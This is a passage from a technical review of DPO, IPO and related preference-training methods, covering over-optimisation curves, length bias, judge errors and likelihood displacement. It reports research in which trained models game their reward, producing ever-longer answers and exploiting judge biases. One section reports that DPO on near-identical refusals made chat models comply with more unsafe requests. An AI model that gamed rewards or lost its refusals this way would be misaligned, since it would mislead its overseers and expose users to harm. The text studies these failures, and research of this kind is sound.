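Wills and colleagues have since proposed contextual preference accuracy, a measure closer to what DPO optimises. It counts a pair as correct if training raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, even if the rejected response is still more likely. They prove that the shortfall from the best possible accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss). This bound guarantees a shortfall below 10 percentage points only if the excess loss is below 0.005. They do not present this accuracy as a measure of quality, since both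 responses can become less likely while their ratio improves.

*Mind the Gap* proves a more pessimistic theorem, that for models of a certain kind, a nearly minimal loss does not limit the ranking error. The proof uses a dataset of one pair of responses, which are so similar that every model in the class gives them almost the same score. A model that scores everything zero then has nearly the lowest possible loss, but it does not rank the pair correctly.

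The theorem depends on this limit on score differences. A model that can scale up its scores without bound can separate any pair, and the paper proves that on a finite dataset with consistent labels, such a model reaches zero ranking error as its loss goes to zero. The failure also concerns near-synonyms, where a wrong order matters little to users.

The proposed remedy, structure-aware DPO, subtracts a target from the margin inside the logistic loss. The target grows with the difference in meaning between the two responses. On UltraFeedback, the method ranked 70% of the most ambiguous pairs correctly, compared with 59% for DPO. In a separate test, a judge model preferred its responses to DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons.

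Another experiment fits the explanation less well. The new method is meant to avoid inventing distinctions between synonyms, but on 100 pairs of near-synonyms it reached a margin of 6.3, while DPO stopped at about 1.7. The target is close to zero for such pairs, which makes the two losses almost identical, so something else in the training setup probably caused the difference.

### How much does IPO gain by dropping Bradley-Terry?

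IPO's objective uses win rates, which exist whether or not preferences are transitive. This helps when labels are unanimous, because IPO's target stays finite. The advantage largely disappears when preferences are mixed. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier proof that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, which amounts to their average win rate when all pairs are equally common, and IPO's optimum also ranks them by win rate.

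DPO and IPO can give similar results. In the example with two groups of raters, DPO with β = 0.1 gave the long answer 90% of the time. The comparable IPO setting is τ = 0.025, by the conversion rule from the section on loss shapes, and IPO's optimal policy also gives the long answer 90% of the time and the short one 1%. In the balanced cycle, every response has the same win rate, so IPO stays at the reference model, as DPO does.

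*Mind the Gap* attributes IPO's robustness to a different feature, the target margin built into its loss. In a test that required a margin of 1, IPO met the requirement on 94.5% of pairs and DPO on 71.6%. This is evidence that the squared loss fits a target well, but it does not show that the model writes better responses. The paper's main theorem on margins assumes a loss that never rises as the margin grows. IPO violates this assumption because its loss rises once the margin exceeds the target.

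The Bradley-Terry assumption can also be violated without making the policy worse, as in the balanced cycle, and the policy can deteriorate even when the assumption holds, as in the example by Gopalan and colleagues. Replacing the assumption does not control the probability of responses outside the dataset, which fits the earlier finding that IPO models deteriorate much as DPO models do.

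## How does over-optimisation show up in experiments?

Researchers study over-optimisation by saving copies of a model during training and measuring each copy's distance from the reference model and the quality of its responses. A plot of quality against distance usually rises to a peak and then falls.

### The curve for reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have been too expensive for hundreds of measurements. They treated the gold model's score as the truth and used the model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and tracked the policy's gold score.

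The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and R is the gain in gold score over that policy. The constants α and β are fitted to the measurements, so this β is not the penalty strength in DPO or IPO.

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the slope of the curve is zero, and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β). The peak therefore always comes at 37% of the distance at which the gain returns to zero, or 14% of the KL divergence. If α were 1 and β were 0.5, the gain would peak at 1.36 with a KL divergence of 7.4 and return to zero at a divergence of 55.

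The formula was fitted to data rather than derived from theory, and it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. A different formula, d(α − βd), fitted the results for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

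Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at any given KL divergence. The penalty worked like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same curve in offline training. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. Each run made one pass through about 92,000 human-labelled pairs. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset. The researchers used each model's win rate, the share of comparisons it won, in place of the gold score.

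With all three losses, the final win rate first rose and then fell as weaker penalties let the models move further from the reference model. The same pattern appeared within single runs. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about 25% of the data and then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. That is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Each run had only a few saved checkpoints, so the true peaks may have come somewhat earlier or later.

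At the same β, IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO or SLiC and seemed less prone to over-optimisation. With the largest model, IPO's win rate declined little or not at all. SLiC behaved much like DPO, which is surprising because its loss has a target margin. Perhaps few pairs reached that margin, a log-ratio difference of 20 when β is 0.05.

The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its starting point than larger models at the same settings, had lower win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that with reinforcement learning, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The results probably differ because they kept the reward model fixed when they changed the policy's size. In DPO the policy also acts as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model.

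Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's formula to their win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump when win rate is plotted against d, but they do not favour the logarithmic formula over the quadratic in d. As printed, the formula gives a win rate of zero at d = 0, although a fine-tuned model already wins some comparisons before preference training.

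With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring points may be noise. The hump is still credible because it recurs across losses and model sizes.

An appendix reports one replication, with Gemma 2 2B trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. DPO and SLiC over-optimised again, so the pattern is not limited to Pythia models or Reddit posts. The replication leaves out IPO, so it cannot confirm that IPO is less prone to over-optimisation.

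### Can a developer see the peak coming?

The usual training statistics are poor indicators of over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues compared win rates with the loss and with implicit reward accuracy (the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward). For DPO and SLiC, both statistics were largely unrelated to the win rate. For IPO, accuracy had a weak positive relationship with the win rate, but only because larger models fitted the pairs better and also wrote better summaries. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

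In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss to train some models offline, on stored pairs, and others online, on fresh responses. The online models wrote better responses, even though their accuracy on the stored pairs stayed at around 50% or below, while the offline models reached 60% to 70%.

A falling probability for the preferred responses is not a clear warning either. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the size of this fall on held-out data and found another hump. The models improved at first as the preferred responses became less likely, and their quality declined only after the fall passed some point.

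The developer's only reliable option is then to generate responses from several checkpoints and evaluate them. This takes much less compute than generating responses throughout training, but it loses some of the simplicity that makes offline losses attractive.

### Longer and longer answers

Length is the easiest symptom to measure. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on two datasets in which the preferred responses were only slightly longer. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit data. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and weaker penalties made them even longer.

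Park and colleagues tested how well response length predicts the implicit reward, to find out how a small length bias grew so large. Length explained almost none of the variation in reward on responses from the dataset, but 30% to 46% of it on the trained models' own responses. They conclude that the model extrapolates a bias towards length to responses unlike those in its training data, much as a separate reward model can be inaccurate on unfamiliar text.

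However, part of this correlation follows from how the implicit reward is calculated. The reward is β times the sum of the log-ratios over tokens, and for text that the policy generates, the expected log-ratio at each token is never negative. If it averages 0.1, the sum is 5 for a 50-token response and 10 for a 100-token response. Longer samples would therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards even if the model had learned nothing about length from training. The doubling of the answers' length is better evidence because it does not depend on this calculation.

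The same caveat applies to a similar analysis by Rafailov and colleagues, who found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models with a lower KL divergence. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies more on simple features such as length. This is compatible with weak penalties producing longer answers. A model that moves further from the reference can lengthen its answers and also change in many other ways, so length explains a smaller share of the implicit reward.

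#### Does length explain the early peak?

Park and colleagues think it largely does. In their dialogue experiment, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of the first pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. After that, length and KL divergence kept growing, but the win rate did not improve.

They then added a length correction to the margin. With a correction of 0.01 per token, a pair whose preferred response is 50 tokens longer starts at a margin of 0.5 rather than 0, which lowers its gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.38. Pairs whose preferred response is shorter gain weight. With such a correction, the model improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, less than 40% of its KL divergence, and answers about half as long.

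Rafailov and colleagues tried the same correction on Reddit summaries. It changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Length therefore cannot be the only feature that training exaggerates, although it seems to explain much of the early peak in one dialogue experiment.

### Six loss shapes and a gold judge

Tang and colleagues compared the six loss shapes described earlier in an experiment modelled on Gao's. They trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model on a summarisation dataset and used it to relabel the pairs. They then used the same model to evaluate the trained policies against a strong fixed policy. The policies were much smaller than the gold model, although the paper gives their size as 110 million parameters in one place and 700 million in another.

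All six loss shapes over-optimised. After tuning, they reached a similar peak quality at a similar KL divergence, but they needed different penalty strengths (β). The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best with β at about 1, and most of the others with β at about 10. The model trained with DPO drifted far from its starting point and lost quality when β was 0.01, while at 100 it stayed so close that it could hardly improve.

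Runs with different values of β also fell on nearly the same curve of quality against KL divergence. A weaker penalty with fewer steps could reach the same KL divergence and quality as a stronger penalty with more steps. This resembles Gao's finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping.

In the experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so some of the decline in quality could reflect differences between human and GPT-4 preferences. Here one model both labelled the pairs and judged the results, and quality still fell, so over-optimisation does not require disagreement between the labeller and the judge.

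In another test, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and had PaLM 2, a Google language model, judge 2,000 summaries. The loss shapes again reached similar peaks, but almost all did best with β between 0.1 and 1. The best β for DPO was at least ten times smaller than before, although the task was still summarisation. A β tuned on one set of labels and one judge may therefore be a poor guide for another.

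### Is IPO more robust or not?

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO over-optimised less, while Tang and colleagues, who were studying a different question, found little difference between the shapes of the losses.

| | Rafailov and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | DPO, IPO, SLiC | Six shapes, including these three |
| Policies | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters | Under 1 billion parameters |
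| Labels | People | 11-billion-parameter gold model |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | The same gold model |
| Comparison of losses | At the same β | At each loss's best β |
| Result | IPO moves less and declines less | Similar peaks at similar KL divergence |

At the same β, the shape of IPO's loss restrains the policy more than DPO's does, so IPO runs tend to end at a lower KL divergence and show less of the decline in quality. But Tang and colleagues found no clear sign that policies trained with IPO produce better responses than those trained with DPO at the same KL divergence, or that they reach a higher peak after tuning.

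At low β, Tang and colleagues saw almost no difference in KL divergence between the loss shapes, whereas Rafailov and colleagues saw policies trained with IPO drift less across their settings. Training length may explain the discrepancy. Tang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps of 32 pairs, or 640,000 pairs, about seven times as many as in a run by Rafailov and colleagues. A longer run gives a weakly restrained policy more time to drift, whichever loss is used.

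IPO's greater restraint at a given β still helps a developer who can do only one run, because a badly chosen β does less damage. This benefit shrinks as the developer tries more values of β or checks more checkpoints.

### Other datasets and larger models

The 2024 comparison of online and offline training found the same pattern on more kinds of data. With the IPO loss, quality as judged by an 11-billion-parameter gold model rose and then fell, both offline and online, on summarisation, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and comparisons from a public chatbot arena. Online training reached higher peaks, even though only the offline runs were tuned. Its lead was smaller on the harmlessness and arena data, and it persisted with larger policies.

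More recent models still show the early peak. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the gold-judge experiment with Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries. With β at 0.01, quality peaked after 30% to 40% of the data for DPO and most existing variants designed to limit over-optimisation, then fell as the KL divergence grew, much as in the Pythia runs. The results are averages over three random seeds, so a single bad run probably doesn't explain them.

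*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) also found that DPO and IPO reach about the same peak performance after tuning. It tuned eight losses, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, the win rate rose from 35.6% after fine-tuning to 91.2% with DPO and 91.4% with IPO. Scores this high leave little room for differences, but the two losses also performed about equally on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback, scored 19.0% there with DPO and 19.1% with IPO, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

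Whether a loss compares two responses or pushes each one up or down separately mattered more on that benchmark. The four losses that compare responses, including DPO and IPO, scored between 19.0% and 21.5%, while four that treat them separately scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. Mistral 7B showed the same split, but the 3-billion-parameter model did not show it clearly. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the separate losses use capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt, which does not improve the ranking. These results concern peak quality and do not show that paired losses over-optimise less.

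Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, but they compared only peak scores and did not track the decline. None of these experiments tracks the full rise and fall in performance for a model above 8 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues stopped at 6.9 billion because they lacked computing power. Their results suggest that larger models over-optimise less at the same settings, but three sizes from one model family are weak evidence about models ten or a hundred times larger.

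### What can a model judge miss?

Almost all of this evidence depends on one model judging another. Judges make mistakes, and the effect depends on whether the mistakes are random.

A judge's random mistakes make the rise and fall in win rate look smaller than it is. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a 2026 paper on model judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored responses one at a time, and their scores agreed with human preferences in 80% of pairs on average. On InstruSum, a summarisation dataset, agreement was 71.5%. If a judge with 80% agreement makes its mistakes at random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 56%, while 50% still appears as 50%. A real decline of 10 points then appears as 6 points, or as about 4 at 71.5% agreement. A decline that small could easily go unnoticed in a single run with 256 prompts.

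*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports that judges also do worse when the systems they compare are close in quality. Neighbouring checkpoints around a peak are close in quality, so a judge may detect a large decline but misplace where it began. The choice of judge also matters, as rankings by Llama 3.1 70B correlated at 0.90 or higher with the human ranking, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B.

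Systematic judging errors can change the shape of the win-rate curve. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in their answers. If a judge favours long answers and training makes answers longer, the win rate can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. The measured peak then comes too late and the decline looks too small. The win rates in these experiments fell despite this bias, which makes the humps more convincing, but the bias may account for some of the early gains.

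Using the same gold model to label the preference data and judge the outputs keeps the labels and the judge consistent, but the gold model only approximates human judgement. As a policy moves away from the reference model, it produces text increasingly unlike the gold model's training data, so the gold scores may become less reliable in the region where quality is expected to decline.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy trained on an AI judge's labels inherits that judge's biases. If a related model then evaluates the policy, it may reward the same biases. This is a concern for the UltraFeedback results above, because GPT models both labelled the training data and judged the answers.

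Over-optimisation can do damage that is measurable without relying on a judge's taste. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes models that turn requests about sound into structured settings, and measures how often the output has the required format. Offline DPO failed on this measure when β was low, and a very high β could also make the format harder to learn. This evidence is rough, because the test used only four values of β (0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1) and the standard DPO loss is constant at β = 0.

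An average win rate can also miss rare failures. If a model behaves badly on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 256 contains two or three such cases on average, and about 8% of samples contain none. Even if the judge marked every such case as a loss, the win rate would fall by at most about one percentage point. Reddit summaries are also weak evidence of how a model responds to harmful requests. Measuring that requires separate tests for unsafe answers and needless refusals.

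## Why does probability move to responses that nobody rated?

Offline training never scores a response outside the dataset, yet the trained models get worse at writing new ones. Probabilities sum to one, so when the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, others must become more likely. This can happen because the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined, so many different policies have the same loss. It can also happen because responses share the model's weights, so a step that widens the margin between one pair of responses changes the probabilities of others that no labeller has seen.

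### What finite comparisons leave open

In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues write each comparison as a vector with one entry for every possible prompt-response pair. The entry is +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. If v is the vector of the policy's log-ratios, log(π / π_ref), its dot product with a comparison vector is h, the log-ratio difference that the loss depends on. Stacking the comparison vectors as rows gives a matrix Q, whose null space contains every change to v that leaves every h in the dataset unchanged.

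With three responses, a label for y₁ over y₂ is the vector (1, −1, 0). Adding (c, c, 0) to v does not change h. If c is negative, y₁ and y₂ both lose probability, and y₃ can gain what they lose because its entry in the label is zero. Real datasets leave far more of v undetermined. The 92,000 Reddit comparisons can fix v along at most 92,000 directions, while v has an entry for every response the model could write to every prompt.

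Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other y₂ to y₁, and a third response, y₃, that nobody rated. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) minimises the loss, but so does (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), which gives almost all the probability to y₃. The loss stays at its minimum as the policy approaches (0, 0, 1) with y₁ and y₂ equally likely, although the log-ratios are undefined at (0, 0, 1) itself.

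Their general proposition requires the null space to include a change that affects responses in the dataset. This condition always holds here, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding the same constant to both log-probabilities never changes h. They call the condition harder to satisfy and suggest that conflicting preferences can satisfy it, but the conflict only adds a finite minimum, which DPO's loss lacks when a pair has a single label.

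*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly attributes the simultaneous fall in both responses' probabilities to an unnormalised implicit reward, since the loss does not account for the distribution of unseen responses.

Rafailov and colleagues argue in an appendix that a DPO policy implies a value for each partial response, and that this value depends on all possible next tokens, including those that never follow it in the data. Suppose three tokens are equally likely under the reference model and lead to future values of 0, 0 and 1. The partial response is then worth 0.34 when the penalty weight β is 10 and 0.89 when it is 0.1. With a weak penalty, one overvalued token can largely determine this value, even if no labeller ever saw that token. This fits the finding that weak penalties lead to more over-optimisation, but it is an interpretation of the trained policy,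 and no experiment in the paper isolates the effect.

### A tree with 27 paths

Nobody can list every response a language model might give, so Rafailov and colleagues built a small model that makes three choices in a row, with three options each. This gives 27 possible paths through a tree. Each path represents a response, and they could compute its probability exactly.

They first fine-tuned a small recurrent neural network on three of the paths. They then trained it on a single preference between two of those three, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the preference data, often concentrating it on a few of them. The probabilities of the two compared paths could fall sharply. The pattern was similar for all three values of β.

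The DPO runs were noisy. In one run with β at 0.1, the preferred path seemed to keep much of its probability, and the distribution of probability differed across three repetitions. Such variation is expected if the loss does not determine the result. However, a single comparison is an extreme case, which Rafailov and colleagues chose to exaggerate the shortage of data.

### Why freedom alone does not cause drift

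The null space shows where the policy could move without raising the loss, but not why training would move it there. Suppose each response had its own independently adjustable score, and the model turned these scores into probabilities. A DPO step would then raise the preferred response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the other scores unchanged, so the preferred response would always become more likely. In the earlier example of two policies with the same loss, training would end with probabilities of about 0.31 and 0.05 for the two compared responses, close to the policy a developer would want.

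A language model has no separate score for each response. It converts the text so far into a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and compares this with a stored output vector for every token. The better the match, the more probable the token. When training changes the hidden state to favour one token, every other token's match changes too.

### Training on No over Never

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss also falls. It calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

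Earlier papers had attributed this shift to limited model capacity, long responses, interactions between training examples or the initial fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt gave the model a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked if it was something the model would say. Each model first went through one round of fine-tuning on suitable answers, then 100 steps of DPO with β set to 0.1.

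| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
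| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

Each figure is the largest fall between any two training steps, averaged over runs on different prompts, so some of the probability may have returned later. A large fall is not always harmful. Llama's "Yes" lost almost all its probability, but the tokens that gained differed from it only in capitals or a leading space. The two rows for No over Never are more worrying, because the models moved towards agreeing with statements they were being trained to reject. Models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning showed similar results, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause.

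#### Why Yes gains

Suppose, as a simplification, that one coordinate of the hidden state separates negative answers from affirmative ones, and that the output vectors for Never, No and Yes have the values −2, −1 and +1 in that coordinate. To favour No over Never, training moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = +1, which also makes Yes more likely.

If No starts at 0.8 and Never and Yes at 0.1 each, moving the hidden state by one unit changes the probabilities to 0.51 for No, 0.02 for Never and 0.47 for Yes. The ratio of No to Never rises from 8 to about 22, so the loss falls. But No loses more than a third of its probability, and all the probability that No and Never lose goes to Yes.

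Razin and colleagues prove a general version. For one pair of single-token responses, the preferred token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to:

(W₊ − W̄) · (W₊ − W₋) + (1 − π₊ + π₋) × ‖h‖²

W₊ and W₋ are the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens, π₊ and π₋ are their probabilities, and W̄ is the average output vector of all tokens, weighted by probability. Here h is the hidden state, not the log-ratio difference. The second term comes from training the output vectors and is never negative. The first comes from training the hidden state, and it can be negative when W₊ and W₋ are similar or when the output vectors of other likely tokens lie in the direction of W₊ − W₋. If the first term is negative and larger in magnitude than the second, the preferred token becomes less likely.

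### Measuring similarity as the model represents it

For longer responses, what matters is how similar the hidden states are along the two texts. Razin and colleagues turn this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

H₊ is the sum of the hidden states over all positions in the preferred response, and H₋ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The score simplifies their theorem, which multiplies each pair of hidden states by a coefficient. They set every coefficient to one because, on average, over 69% were positive in the models and datasets they checked. The theorem also assumes that training can adjust each hidden state freely.

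Despite these simplifications, the score predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and became more likely in the groups with low scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the responses and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict the loss of probability.

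The score depends partly on length. If every hidden state were the same vector, a pair with a 50-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected one would have a positive score, and swapping the lengths would make the score negative. In the data, pairs with high scores tended to have longer rejected responses, so Razin and colleagues normalised the score for length before using it to select training data.

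*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls displacement a critical issue. It treats a preference pair as noisy when the two responses are similar according to the model, because the pair's preference signal is then weak or ambiguous.

### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. A refusal always counted as preferred over a non-refusal. If both responses were the same type, a general-purpose reward model picked the preferred one. The researchers trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

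DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. A trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain this, because the models were trained only to refuse. Some prompts that had originally produced two refusals produced a compliant answer after training.

The composition of the data explains much of the result. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the label only recorded which refusal the reward model scored higher. Training on such a pair resembles training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". The two refusals have similar hidden states, and the pair contains no compliant response for training to make less likely. Choosing the winner at random for these pairs gave similar results, so the reward model's choice between refusals was not the cause.

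When the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, the refusal rate fell about as much as it had on the full dataset. It also fell when they used only pairs of two non-refusals. The CHES score does not fully explain the second result, because similarity predicts that a preferred response will lose probability, but not which responses will gain it. Lowering the probability of a compliant answer could just as well have produced more refusals. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say in general where the probability goes.

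Training with DPO on the benchmark's own human-labelled responses, which came from a varied set of models, did not cause displacement. Keeping only the pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores also prevented the drop in refusals (the next section compares this remedy with others). The experiment is therefore strong evidence against training on pairs of near-identical refusals, but weaker evidence against using DPO for safety in general. It also measured only whether the two models refused, not how harmful their compliant answers were.

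### What the rejected response contributes

Some researchers blame the part of the loss that lowers the probability of the rejected response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that lowering this probability can bring the loss close to its minimum, whatever happens to the preferred response. In their example, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With β at 0.1, a policy that moves them to 0.9 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.62. A policy that moves them to 0.1 and 0.000001 has a loss of 0.31, even though the preferred response's probability has fallen by three quarters.

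The example exaggerates the imbalance. A response that starts with a probability of 0.4 can rise by a factor of at most 2.5, while the rejected one can fall without limit. But a full-length response may start at 10^−30, so its probability can rise by a much larger factor. For long texts, the formula therefore doesn't force training to act mainly by lowering the probability of the rejected response.

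Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) argue in *3D-Properties* that the imbalance grows during training. They show that the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability is π₊/π₋ times as large as the gradient with respect to the preferred response's probability, a ratio that becomes very large as the rejected response becomes rarer. Their argument has the same flaw as Tan's argument for the stable preference loss, which is that training adjusts the model's weights rather than adjusting probabilities directly. The gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal in size and opposite in sign.

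#### Squeezing

A better explanation is that when training lowers an unlikely response, it also shifts probability among the other responses, towards the most likely one. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down only the last. The gradient raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. After one large step, of size 1, the four probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token has gained ten percentage points, although the rejected token started with only one. Most of the gain came from the two middle tokens, which nobody rejected.

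If two responses differ only in their last token, this side effect cancels in DPO, because the upward push on the preferred token acts on the same distribution. Once two longer responses diverge, their later tokens have different contexts, so each later token of the rejected response is pushed down with no matching upward push on the same distribution. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls the outcome squeezing, in which the model concentrates probability on outputs that already had high probability, while the preferred and rejected responses both lose it.

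The squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected response was already unlikely. DPO's weight does not prevent this, because it depends on the margin and not on the response's probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces squeezing to these "easy negatives" and finds that the weight often does not shrink enough to suppress their effect.

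This predicts less damage when the model writes its own rejected responses, because these are more likely under the policy. Yan and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems with two Baichuan2 models. They took the preferred and rejected responses either from the model or from outside sources. GPT-4 marked the answers out of five, and the table gives the share that received full marks.

| Source of preferred / rejected responses | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
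|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model / model | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside / model | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model / outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside / outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model fits the prediction well, since both settings with outside rejected responses made it worse. The larger model doesn't fit, because it did almost as well with entirely outside data as with its own responses. Displacement still occurred in the refusal experiment, which used the models' own responses. Fresh responses may avoid easy negatives, but they are often similar to each other, which creates the other condition for displacement.

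The gradient from rejected responses may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's gradient into parts from preferred and rejected responses. The preferred part mainly moved the model towards the behaviour in the training data. The rejected part had no clear effect on that behaviour, but later in training it changed how the model responded to unfamiliar inputs. The study suggests this may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. If so, weakening the rejected part could remove some of DPO's benefit along with the damage.

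### Is the fall to be expected?

According to *From r to Q∗* (2024), the preferred responses should become less likely. The argument starts from an identity:

E[β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] = −β × KL(π_ref ‖ π), averaged over responses y drawn from π_ref

The KL divergence here runs from the reference model to the policy, the reverse of the usual penalty. It is zero at the start of training and positive as soon as the policy changes, so the average implicit reward of the reference model's responses must fall. Suppose a policy starts by giving two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. One log-probability rises by 0.59 and the other falls by 1.61, so the average falls by 0.51, even if the change improves the policy.

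Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. These responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability should fall too. Tests with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries supported this. After fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses fell while the gap between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the implicit rewards showed little trend, and those of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

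Rafailov and colleagues go further and describe some fall in the probability of preferred responses as necessary for improvement, because win rates in their experiments first rose as those responses became less likely. A simple example shows why this can be right. Suppose three responses have equal probability and true rewards of 3, 1 and 0, and the dataset compares only the last two. With β at 1, the best policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The dataset's preferred response should therefore lose two thirds of its probability, because a better response exists.

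However, the identity does not determine which responses gain probability. It would still hold if the unseen response had a reward of −3 and the policy moved towards it. It also applies to new samples from the reference model, not necessarily to the training examples. A policy could make every training response 1,000 times as likely while taking almost no probability from other responses, as long as each training response still had a tiny probability. So although the probabilities of training responses often fall, this is not mathematically required.

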